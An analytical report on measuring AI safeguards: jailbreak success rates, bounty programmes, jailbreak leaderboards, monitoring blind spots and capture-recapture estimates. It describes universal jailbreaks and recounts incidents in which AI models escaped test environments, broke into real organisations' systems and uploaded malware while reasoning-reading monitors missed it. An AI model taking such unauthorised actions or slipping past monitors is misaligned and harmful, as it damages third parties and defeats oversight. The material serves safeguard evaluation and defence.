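Most people who trigger a safeguard by accident reword the question or give up, but an attacker keeps trying, perhaps hundreds of times, and may learn something from each refusal. To judge how well a safeguard resists attackers, a team needs to know how often attacks succeed and how much work it takes to find one that works reliably.

### Attack success rate and repeated tries

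The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful reply. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Number of tries | Chance of a success at 1% per try | Chance of a success at 0.1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

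A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries 100 times. If the developer cuts the attacker's success rate tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of getting through. Those extra attempts are a much bigger obstacle for someone typing by hand than for someone using a script.

Real tries are rarely independent. A 1% success rate might mean that the model answers every harmful request 1% of the time, or that it always answers one request in 100 and never answers the others. Repeating a request helps only in the first case. Bans also limit the number of tries. If each failed try carries a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 17% chance of getting a harmful reply before being banned, though opening new accounts would improve those odds.

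Reports of a compliance rate need to include the number of tries per request. Timm and colleagues tested how models respond to harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent each request ten times and counted the model as compliant if at least one reply passed their grader. Under that rule, a model with a 1% chance of complying on each independent try would score 9.6%.

The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate just as much. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, against versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no classifiers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with prompts from human red-teaming and 86% of the time with automatically generated prompts. The red-teamers had apparently altered many of their questions so much that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful reply only 16% of the time. The researchers had removed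 prompts that failed in this way from the automatic set. Adding classifiers cut the two rates to 0.5% and under 5%, which are reductions of 28-fold and at least 17-fold. These reductions are much closer to each other than the original rates are.

MLCommons, an organisation that develops industry-standard benchmarks, measures a model's "resilience gap", which is the drop in its safety performance under jailbreak attack. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than in their ordinary safety rating, though that count doesn't show how large the gaps were. A model with a smaller gap can also be less safe overall. For example, a model that responds safely to 60% of plain harmful requests and 55% of jailbreaks has a gap of 5 points, while one that scores 99% and 85% has a gap of 14 points but is far safer in both conditions.

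### From one harmful reply to a universal jailbreak

A single harmful reply may be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic argued in a 2025 paper that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to the vast majority of the questions that arise. If a project needs ten answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works across the questions. Evaluators therefore often measure how many hours, queries or dollars it takes to find one.

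Measuring an attacker's effort in hours, queries or dollars can mislead. An expert can do far more in an hour than a beginner, and participants often estimate their own hours. A script can send thousands of nearly identical queries, which makes a safeguard look strong if testers divide successes by queries. Dollar figures based on the price of using a model leave out wages.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions under two attacks that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Developers probably can't count on this loss of accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's universal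 jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The best-documented attempts to measure attackers' effort come from Anthropic. For its 2025 paper, the company invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic estimated from usage logs and surveys that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

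The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine answered more than six questions in that much detail, but the researchers concluded that the most successful reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports.

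But the classifiers in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. Anthropic then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This is the version that let through under 5% of the automatically generated attacks.

The thousands of hours of human attacks tested a different system from the one on which the 0.38% was measured. No bounty participants attacked the practical version, so the paper doesn't show that a system with so few refusals could have survived their attacks. The 0.38% is also uncertain because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules covered the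 full range of weapons topics.

### The 2026 versions

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers attack four safeguard designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals below treat discoveries as rare, independent events whose count follows a Poisson distribution.

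| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

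The newer design's rate is about half the older design's, but the counts are too small to support the paper's claim that the newer design is clearly more robust. The 2 discoveries for the newer design are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2, and the 13 for the older design with one from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing these ranges by each design's number of queries gives the intervals in the table, and the older design's interval lies almost entirely inside the newer design's.

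Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so the difference is worth testing directly. The newer design received about 25% of the two designs' combined queries. If both were equally robust, there would be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the newer one. The corresponding chance for the final version against the 2025 design is 15%. Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that low would occur about 4.5% of the time if they were no better than the old design.

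These calculations understate the uncertainty. The four designs guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the payments and replaced half the questions before testing the last two designs. Several vulnerabilities may also have come from one person or one idea, in which case they aren't independent.

The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is encouraging but not decisive. Red-teamers had found four such jailbreaks in the 2025 design, and at the same rate per query, 198,000 queries would produce none about 32% of the time. How people divide the hours also matters. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of sustained work, 17 people spending 100 hours each might find it, but 174 people spending 10 hours each probably wouldn't. The only universal jailbreak that participants found in the second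 design took 100 hours, by the finder's estimate.

Anthropic also has evidence that a system can pass a bounty programme and still be vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. Participants in the programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding one. Experts outside the programme then found several, according to a footnote in the paper, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final version is a different system, but it has passed only a smaller test of the same kind.

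The evidence on cost is firmer. The final version needs 3.5% of the computing power used by Anthropic's implementation of the 2025 design for this comparison. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The paper's headline comparison of refusal rates, 0.38% with 0.05%, overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The two intermediate designs refused less than 0.04%.

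### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, compares how well different companies' models resist jailbreaks. To build it, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed by one experienced red-teamer. They tried all 1,500 on each model with a few requests, then tested the ones that did well on more. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains.

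| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

The 75% criterion is stricter than it looks because FAR.AI's grader misses some real jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of them in validation, and if that rate applies here, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed 33%, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and would usually fail the test. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of these four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology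 on the older Grok 4.3.

The average costs are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it works, so FAR.AI also modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate counts near-duplicate jailbreaks as less than separate discoveries. In the four domains other than biology, this attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

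Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. With the second method, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains, at $206. The post also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since it counts attacks that were universal within any single domain and found none in biology.

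For the two models that nobody broke, FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000 to find, if one exists. The calculation starts from this approximation:

cost ≈ price per try × tries per candidate × (candidates tested / candidates that work)

With no working candidates, the last term would require dividing by zero. FAR.AI replaces the zero with about 3, following the rule of three. After 1,000 failed candidates, it therefore assumes that an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, and the bound is the price of trying that many.

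The $14,000 bound therefore depends on both how long FAR.AI searched and how strong the models are. By this formula, testing twice as many candidates without success would have roughly doubled the bound. FAR.AI gives the same bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology. The bound also applies only to attackers who pick attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection, and they have better options. On Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

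### Why fixed attacks understate skilled attackers

Even FAR.AI's expert attacks were static, meaning that the red-teamer wrote them in advance and didn't adjust them to a model's responses, whereas a skilled attacker would. Those responses help an attacker in the way that clicks help someone open a combination lock. A lock with three dials of 20 numbers each could take up to 8,000 tries if the person learns only whether it has opened, but at most 60 if each dial clicks at the right number.

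Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stall, so the omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On 3 August, about three weeks after FAR.AI's tests, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave heads FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard.

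FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily found combination of these static attacks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails the test is weak against methods that other companies already block. FAR.AI doesn't present the test as proof of security, and better methods may still work against a model that passes. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for identifying poor safeguards than for choosing between good ones. It also provides little evidence about agents, because FAR.AI tested the models only in chat.

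### How long experts take

AISI measures how long its own experts, who can adapt their attacks to each model, need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required the expert to develop a new jailbreak.

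The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The improvement is probably real, but its size is a very rough estimate because each system was tested only once. Search times can vary a lot by chance. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 hours, one test in 20 will end within about 21 minutes and one in 20 will take longer than 21 hours. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap this large in favour of the newer one would appear about 2% of the time under the same assumption.

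Differences between topics can be nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared a jailbreak time of 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that reports only its biology result would therefore make its safeguards look much stronger than they are for other requests. Davies also said that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to jailbreak.

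More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. The jailbreak times come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they aren't estimates for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They also measure how long experts took, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took experts 7 hours.

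### What bug bounties can show

Bug bounties bring in people who may have ideas that the developer's staff haven't had. A successful report is strong evidence of a weakness, because the developer can check it by repeating the jailbreak. It may also reveal a fault outside the classifier. In Anthropic's 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users receive some text after the classifier had flagged it.

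A bounty that finds nothing is harder to interpret, partly because the payment affects who takes part and how long they keep going. In the 2026 programme, the basic maximum was $35,000. For a participant who expects to need 100 hours and estimates a 5% chance of winning that amount, the expected payment is $17.50 an hour, which is unlikely to attract a leading security researcher. In 2025, participants earned their payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve the jailbreak further.

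Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that secrecy agreements deter some capable people. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission. Outsiders therefore can't count the successful reports or check how quickly the companies fixed the problems. A short delay before publication would protect the public while the company works on a fix, but Anthropic's rules cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

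The companies also grade the reports themselves, which gives them an incentive to play down serious ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the grading criteria as hidden, which is only partly true of the programme behind Anthropic's 2026 paper. That programme published its pass mark and gave participants the criteria for earlier questions. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's decisions about individual reports. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic now has a more open channel that requires no secrecy agreement but pays nothing, and it has worked with other companies on a shared severity scale.

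The absence of reports means even less when a company has no proper way to receive them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in the company's newest model.

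## How can a team find what its safeguards miss?

Bounties and leaderboards expose weaknesses that somebody looked for. A safeguards system can also fail for months in a blind spot, which is a kind of harm or a part of the traffic that nobody checks and where failures don't show up in any metric.

The classifier in the worked example flags about 10,095 conversations a day, of which 95 are harmful. Suppose an update leaves it unable to recognise any harm but doesn't change its false positives. The number of flags would fall to about 10,000 a day, but that number typically varies by about 100 either way by chance, so a team that watches only the number of flags would not notice the failure.

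*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a measurement as blind to a type of failure if its readings look the same whether or not that failure is occurring, and no other measurement in use shows the difference. The blindness is incidental if a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up. It is structural if no analysis of the available data could reveal the failure. The broken classifier is an incidental case, because the team could run known harmful conversations through it. If a product keeps no logs, the blindness to its past failures is structural, and the team has to start collecting new data.

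The definition is more useful than the paper's statistics. Bajaj reports that 53% of 36 public incidents were "silent", meaning that no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The incidents come from sources such as court records, regulators' files and the press, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, the true share could be from about 36% to 69%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 incidents, but only by type of failure.

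### Five causes of blind spots

Sometimes no policy names a harm, so reviewers who label conversations against a list of prohibited uses will mark it as harmless. Published tests have the same problem. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) present BELLS, a test of misuse detectors with 11 categories of harm. They say that these cover every type of harm discussed in the literature, but none is specifically about self-harm or harm to children. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) describes a successor with a category for each. BELLS may have counted some requests involving these harms under physical harm or sexual content, but its results couldn't have shown that a detector was failing on them in particular.

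In other cases the policy is complete, but the tests leave out a language, medium or product. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on harmful requests that included some in ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form a picture of the text. The median detector caught 11.6% of the ASCII art requests, and 17 of the 19 detectors caught less than half. A team that tests only ordinary text would miss this weakness.

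People can also spread harm over many messages or accounts. A fraud group could divide its work among 40 accounts, each asking five questions that look like ordinary marketing. Every message scores below the classifier's threshold, and no single account looks suspicious. The team would have to compare accounts to notice that they share payment details or are editing the same text. Neither version of BELLS tests multi-turn conversations, so neither can measure how well detectors catch harm spread this way.

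A grader can mislabel harm that is clearly visible in the record it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour on the record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The monitors would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the malware as unable to do real harm.

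Finally, the system may never log the event. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool that records what AI agents do. In tests, the tool captured all 130 calls to the model and all 430 calls to one type of external tool, but its records averaged only 0.652 out of 1 for overall completeness. A team that checked only those calls would have thought the records were complete.

Different searches suit different causes.

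| Cause of the blind spot | Searches most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| No policy names the harm | Grouping traffic by topic; outside reports |
| No test covers the language, medium or product | Coverage table; planted cases in every product |
| Harm is spread over messages or accounts | Comparing accounts; threat intelligence |
| The grader mislabels the harm | Human labels on a random sample; replaying known incidents |
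| The event is never logged | Planted cases; reports from victims |

### Coverage tables and results by group

A coverage table has a row for each harm and a column for each product, language or medium. Each cell gives the number of tests and the number of failures, so an untested combination shows up as a gap. The figures here are invented.

| Harm | English chat | Swahili chat | Image uploads | Coding agent |
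|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 1,000 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 200 | no test |
| Self-harm | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 60 | no test | no test |
| Malware | 2 of 1,000 | no test | no test | 6 of 300 |

The failure rate for fraud is probably below about 1% in English, but by the rule of three it could be as high as 5% in Swahili. A dashboard that showed only failures would still make fraud look like a bigger problem in English than in Swahili. It would also show no failures for fraud through the coding agent, which nobody has tested.

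*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests that found no failures, and most of it would suit any cell. It asks for the exact numbers of trials and failures, the method of attack and what counts as one trial. It also asks how many replies the testers generated from each prompt (m) and how strongly those replies tend to succeed or fail together (ρ, from 0 to 1). These determine the effective sample size:

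effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 1,000 English fraud tests were ten replies to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt (ρ) was 0.5, they would give about as much information as 182 independent tests.

The template also includes how strongly the result favours one failure rate over another. Zero failures in 60 independent tests is about 12 times as likely if the true rate is 1% as if it is 5%, but only 1.7 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The Swahili fraud result is therefore decent evidence that the safeguard isn't very weak, but almost no evidence that it is very strong.

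A cell can also contain tests that produced no verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. One of them, ModelScan, was correct on all 67 file families for which it reached a verdict. It gave no verdict on the other 68 families with a known label, 48 of which were malicious. If a missing verdict counts as a miss, ModelScan's recall falls from 100% to 31% (22 of 70 malicious families).

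A team can rarely test every combination of harm, language and product. With 11 harms, 20 languages and five products, there are 1,100 combinations, and running 1,000 tests on each would take 1.1 million tests. A team can start where the harm is most severe or the traffic heaviest, and show the untested combinations as empty cells in its results table.

The same rows and columns can organise results from live traffic, but the team should look at rates as well as counts. Suppose reviewers find 900 failures in a million conversations in the main app and 100 failures in 5,000 conversations in a new voice product. The app accounts for 90% of the failures, but the voice product fails about 22 times as often per conversation.

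*High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared ways of choosing which accounts to monitor for abusive replies. The 25 accounts with the most flagged replies covered 75.56% of all flagged replies. But when the researchers chose accounts by the share of replies that were flagged, the flagging rate in held-out data was about 1.86 times as high (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.2). Choosing by count therefore leaves out accounts that receive few replies but a large share of abusive ones. Both methods rely on the same flags, so neither can reveal abuse that the flagging system doesn't recognise.

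### What BELLS found by separating harm from disguise

BELLS is a public example of a coverage table. It sorts requests by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct or disguised with a jailbreak. Mariaccia and colleagues, based mainly at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, collected 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level of harm, including 30 harmful prompts for each category. They also made more than 5,000 disguised versions.

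The test reports one metric for each of the six combinations, but only three count towards the overall score:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection of disguised harm + ¼ × detection of direct harm + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

The false positive rate covers only direct benign prompts. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5, so 0.5 is the score of a useless detector.

The researchers tested five specialised products and six general models. They asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful. The table shows a selection. The headings for the two detection rates appear to be swapped in the paper's main table, so the columns here follow the paper's separate results for direct prompts.

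| Detector | Type | Disguised harm caught | Direct harm caught | False positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
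| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised requests and almost none of the direct ones, a gap that a test made up only of jailbreaks would not have revealed. The result suggests that LLM Guard was reacting to the form of a jailbreak and not to the harm in the request. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested them outside their advertised purpose. They argue that a filter against real misuse has to handle both kinds of request.

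The paper concludes that general ability matters more than specialised training for detecting misuse. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. Mistral Large and NeMo were nearly tied, and NeMo itself used a general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had also helped to label the prompts, which may have favoured it. The score also excluded harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which a detector that reacts to form would wrongly flag.

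Waibl and colleagues tested 33 detectors from 17 developers, including on harmless requests in jailbreak form. The median false positive rate on these requests was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

For ordinary content moderation, the 2025 finding no longer holds. The best specialised detectors and the best general models did not differ significantly in detection, and the typical specialised detector was about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard, a specialised model, performed best on incoming requests, catching 94.9% of harmful ones without flagging any harmless ones. But the test had only 300 harmless requests, all clearly benign. By the rule of three, the actual false positive rate for requests like these could still be as high as 1%, ten times the rate in the worked example.

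Specialised detectors also did better than general models on prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, not injected instructions, so asking about injected instructions might narrow the gap.

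The researchers on the same project also found a flaw in their own test. In an early run, a detector built on a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other detectors. The researchers had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the test prompts, and they suspected that the detector was picking up statistical traces of that model's writing. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the detector's score fell to 94%, and no other detector's score changed much. A team that uses one family of models both to write its tests and to run its safeguards could overestimate recall in the same way.

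### Unlisted uses, planted cases and outside reports

A coverage table has no row for a harm that nobody has thought of. Hazard analysis before launch can identify some of these harms, and reviewing live traffic can identify others. If a model groups conversations by topic, as Anthropic's tool does, staff can look for groups that match no existing policy, have grown quickly, or never trigger a safeguard despite a worrying topic. For example, a group named "messages from a deceased parent" might show that bereaved users are asking the chatbot to impersonate the dead, which few policies would mention.

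Grouping conversations works best for finding uses that are common but unexpected. If the smallest groups contain 1,000 conversations, a harm that occurs 100 times a day will be hidden in a larger group. Stratified sampling is better for finding rare harms that the classifier partly recognises.

A team can also review cases where its safeguards disagree. In a separate experiment, Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A team could ask a model to classify the requests it answered last week and have reviewers read those it flags as harmful. This search takes little effort, but it misses harmful requests that the model answers and then classifies as harmless.

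Planted cases test whether the whole system works, including logging and human review. Staff send known harmful requests through the live product from test accounts, then check whether the classifier flagged them, the log recorded them and a reviewer handled them correctly. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted. The team also has to remove these cases from its prevalence figures.

If Anthropic had sent one planted request a day through each of its contractor platforms, it would probably have found the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons classifiers within a day. But the test has to check the right outcome. In the evaluation of *NovaFabric*, a secret in the test data leaked in every run, yet a check on whether the tool had issued a certificate of redaction would have passed every time.

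If the system catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on cases like these is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Recall could be much lower on real attacks, because staff can plant only what they have thought of. Records of real incidents make better test cases. Anthropic replayed the incident with the malware and two others from its cybersecurity tests. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that guard autonomous coding sessions would have blocked two.

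Reports from users, victims, researchers and other companies can reveal failures that a company's own data don't contain. Victims are an unreliable source because they may not know that anything has happened. A team can also use threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are doing elsewhere. For example, if another developer describes a fraud group's methods, the team can search its own logs for the same pattern.

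### Searching old logs after an incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three intrusions by the next day.

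In each case, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had left the connection open. Claude then gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

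The three intrusions involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random 3,000 of the runs, they would have had an 88% chance of seeing none of the six. Searching every run for a specific sign therefore worked much better than sampling would have, but someone first had to know which sign to look for. Anthropic said that checking the network connections beforehand, monitoring the tests live or reviewing the records more thoroughly could have exposed the problem earlier.

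A search can find failures only in the records it covers. After discovering a fourth intrusion that this review had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

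That result is reassuring, but finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The initial scan would also have dropped any harmful run that showed no sign of internet access.

Staff can also misread the records they find. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. After a longer investigation, the company withdrew its strong claims about Claude's beliefs and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

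The investigation also added a missing test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

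### Estimating what no method found

All these searches produce lists of failures, and a team will want to know how many they missed. Capture–recapture estimates this from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

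Suppose method A finds 80 harmful cases in a month of traffic and method B finds 50, with 20 on both lists. B found 20 of A's 80 cases, or 25%. If B finds 25% of all cases, its 50 cases imply a total of 200. As a formula:

estimated total = cases found by A × cases found by B / cases found by both = 80 × 50 / 20 = 200

| | Found by B | Not found by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 20 | 60 | 80 |
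| Not found by A | 30 | about 90 | about 120 |
| Total | 50 | about 150 | about 200 |

The two methods together found 110 different cases, so they missed about 90, and their combined recall is about 55%. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. With the counts here, it gives a total of about 196, with a 95% interval of roughly 141 to 250. So the number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 30 to 140, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

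*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four such assumptions. Both methods must cover the same fixed population, and the team must be able to match cases between the lists. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a list, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. Reviewers must also remove false positives before the team calculates the estimate. If 20 of A's 80 cases were harmless and only A had flagged them, removing them would lower the estimate from 200 to 150.

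The assumption that a method is equally likely to find every harmful case is likely to fail for safeguards, because some harm is easier for every method to notice. Suppose there are 600 harmful cases, 100 plainly worded and 500 disguised. Method A finds 60% of the plain cases and 4% of the disguised ones, while method B finds 30% and 4%. Within each group, the methods work independently.

| Type of case | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
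|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Disguised | 500 | 20 | 20 | about 1 |
| All | 600 | 80 | 50 | about 19 |

The totals are almost the same as before, and the formula gives about 210. The true number is nearly three times as high. Because both methods find the plain cases, their lists overlap far more than they would if every case were equally easy to find, which makes the search look more thorough than it was. Applying the formula to each group separately would help in principle, but the team may not know that the groups exist. With only about one disguised case on both lists, the estimate for that group would also be nearly worthless.

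A third method can expose this kind of problem. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases in pairs. The pairs gave estimates of 958, 814 and 766 cases for the same population, which led the researchers to suspect that two of the sources were related. After combining those two, they estimated about 803 cases. Even three methods can't reveal cases that none of them is able to catch. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that cases caught by no method are unobservable by definition, so any estimate of their number depends on an assumption.

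Teams sometimes treat the estimate as a minimum, which is reasonable when the two methods tend to find the same cases. When they tend to find different cases, the estimate is too high. In the study by Lan and colleagues, the scanner Fickling found 60 malicious file families and ModelScan found 22, and the published figures imply that both found 12 of the same families. The formula gives 60 × 22 / 12 = 110 families, but there were only 70, and the two scanners together had found them all.

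A safety team would do best to pair two methods that use unrelated evidence, such as a classifier that reads messages and a check for stolen payment cards. Two language models that read the same text are a poor choice, and so are two searches by a team that already knows what one of them should find. Anthropic's July review found three intrusions, and its wider scan found those three and one more. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none remained. But staff knew about all four when they designed the wider scan, so the overlap is hardly evidence that there were no others.

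## How do separate safeguards perform together?

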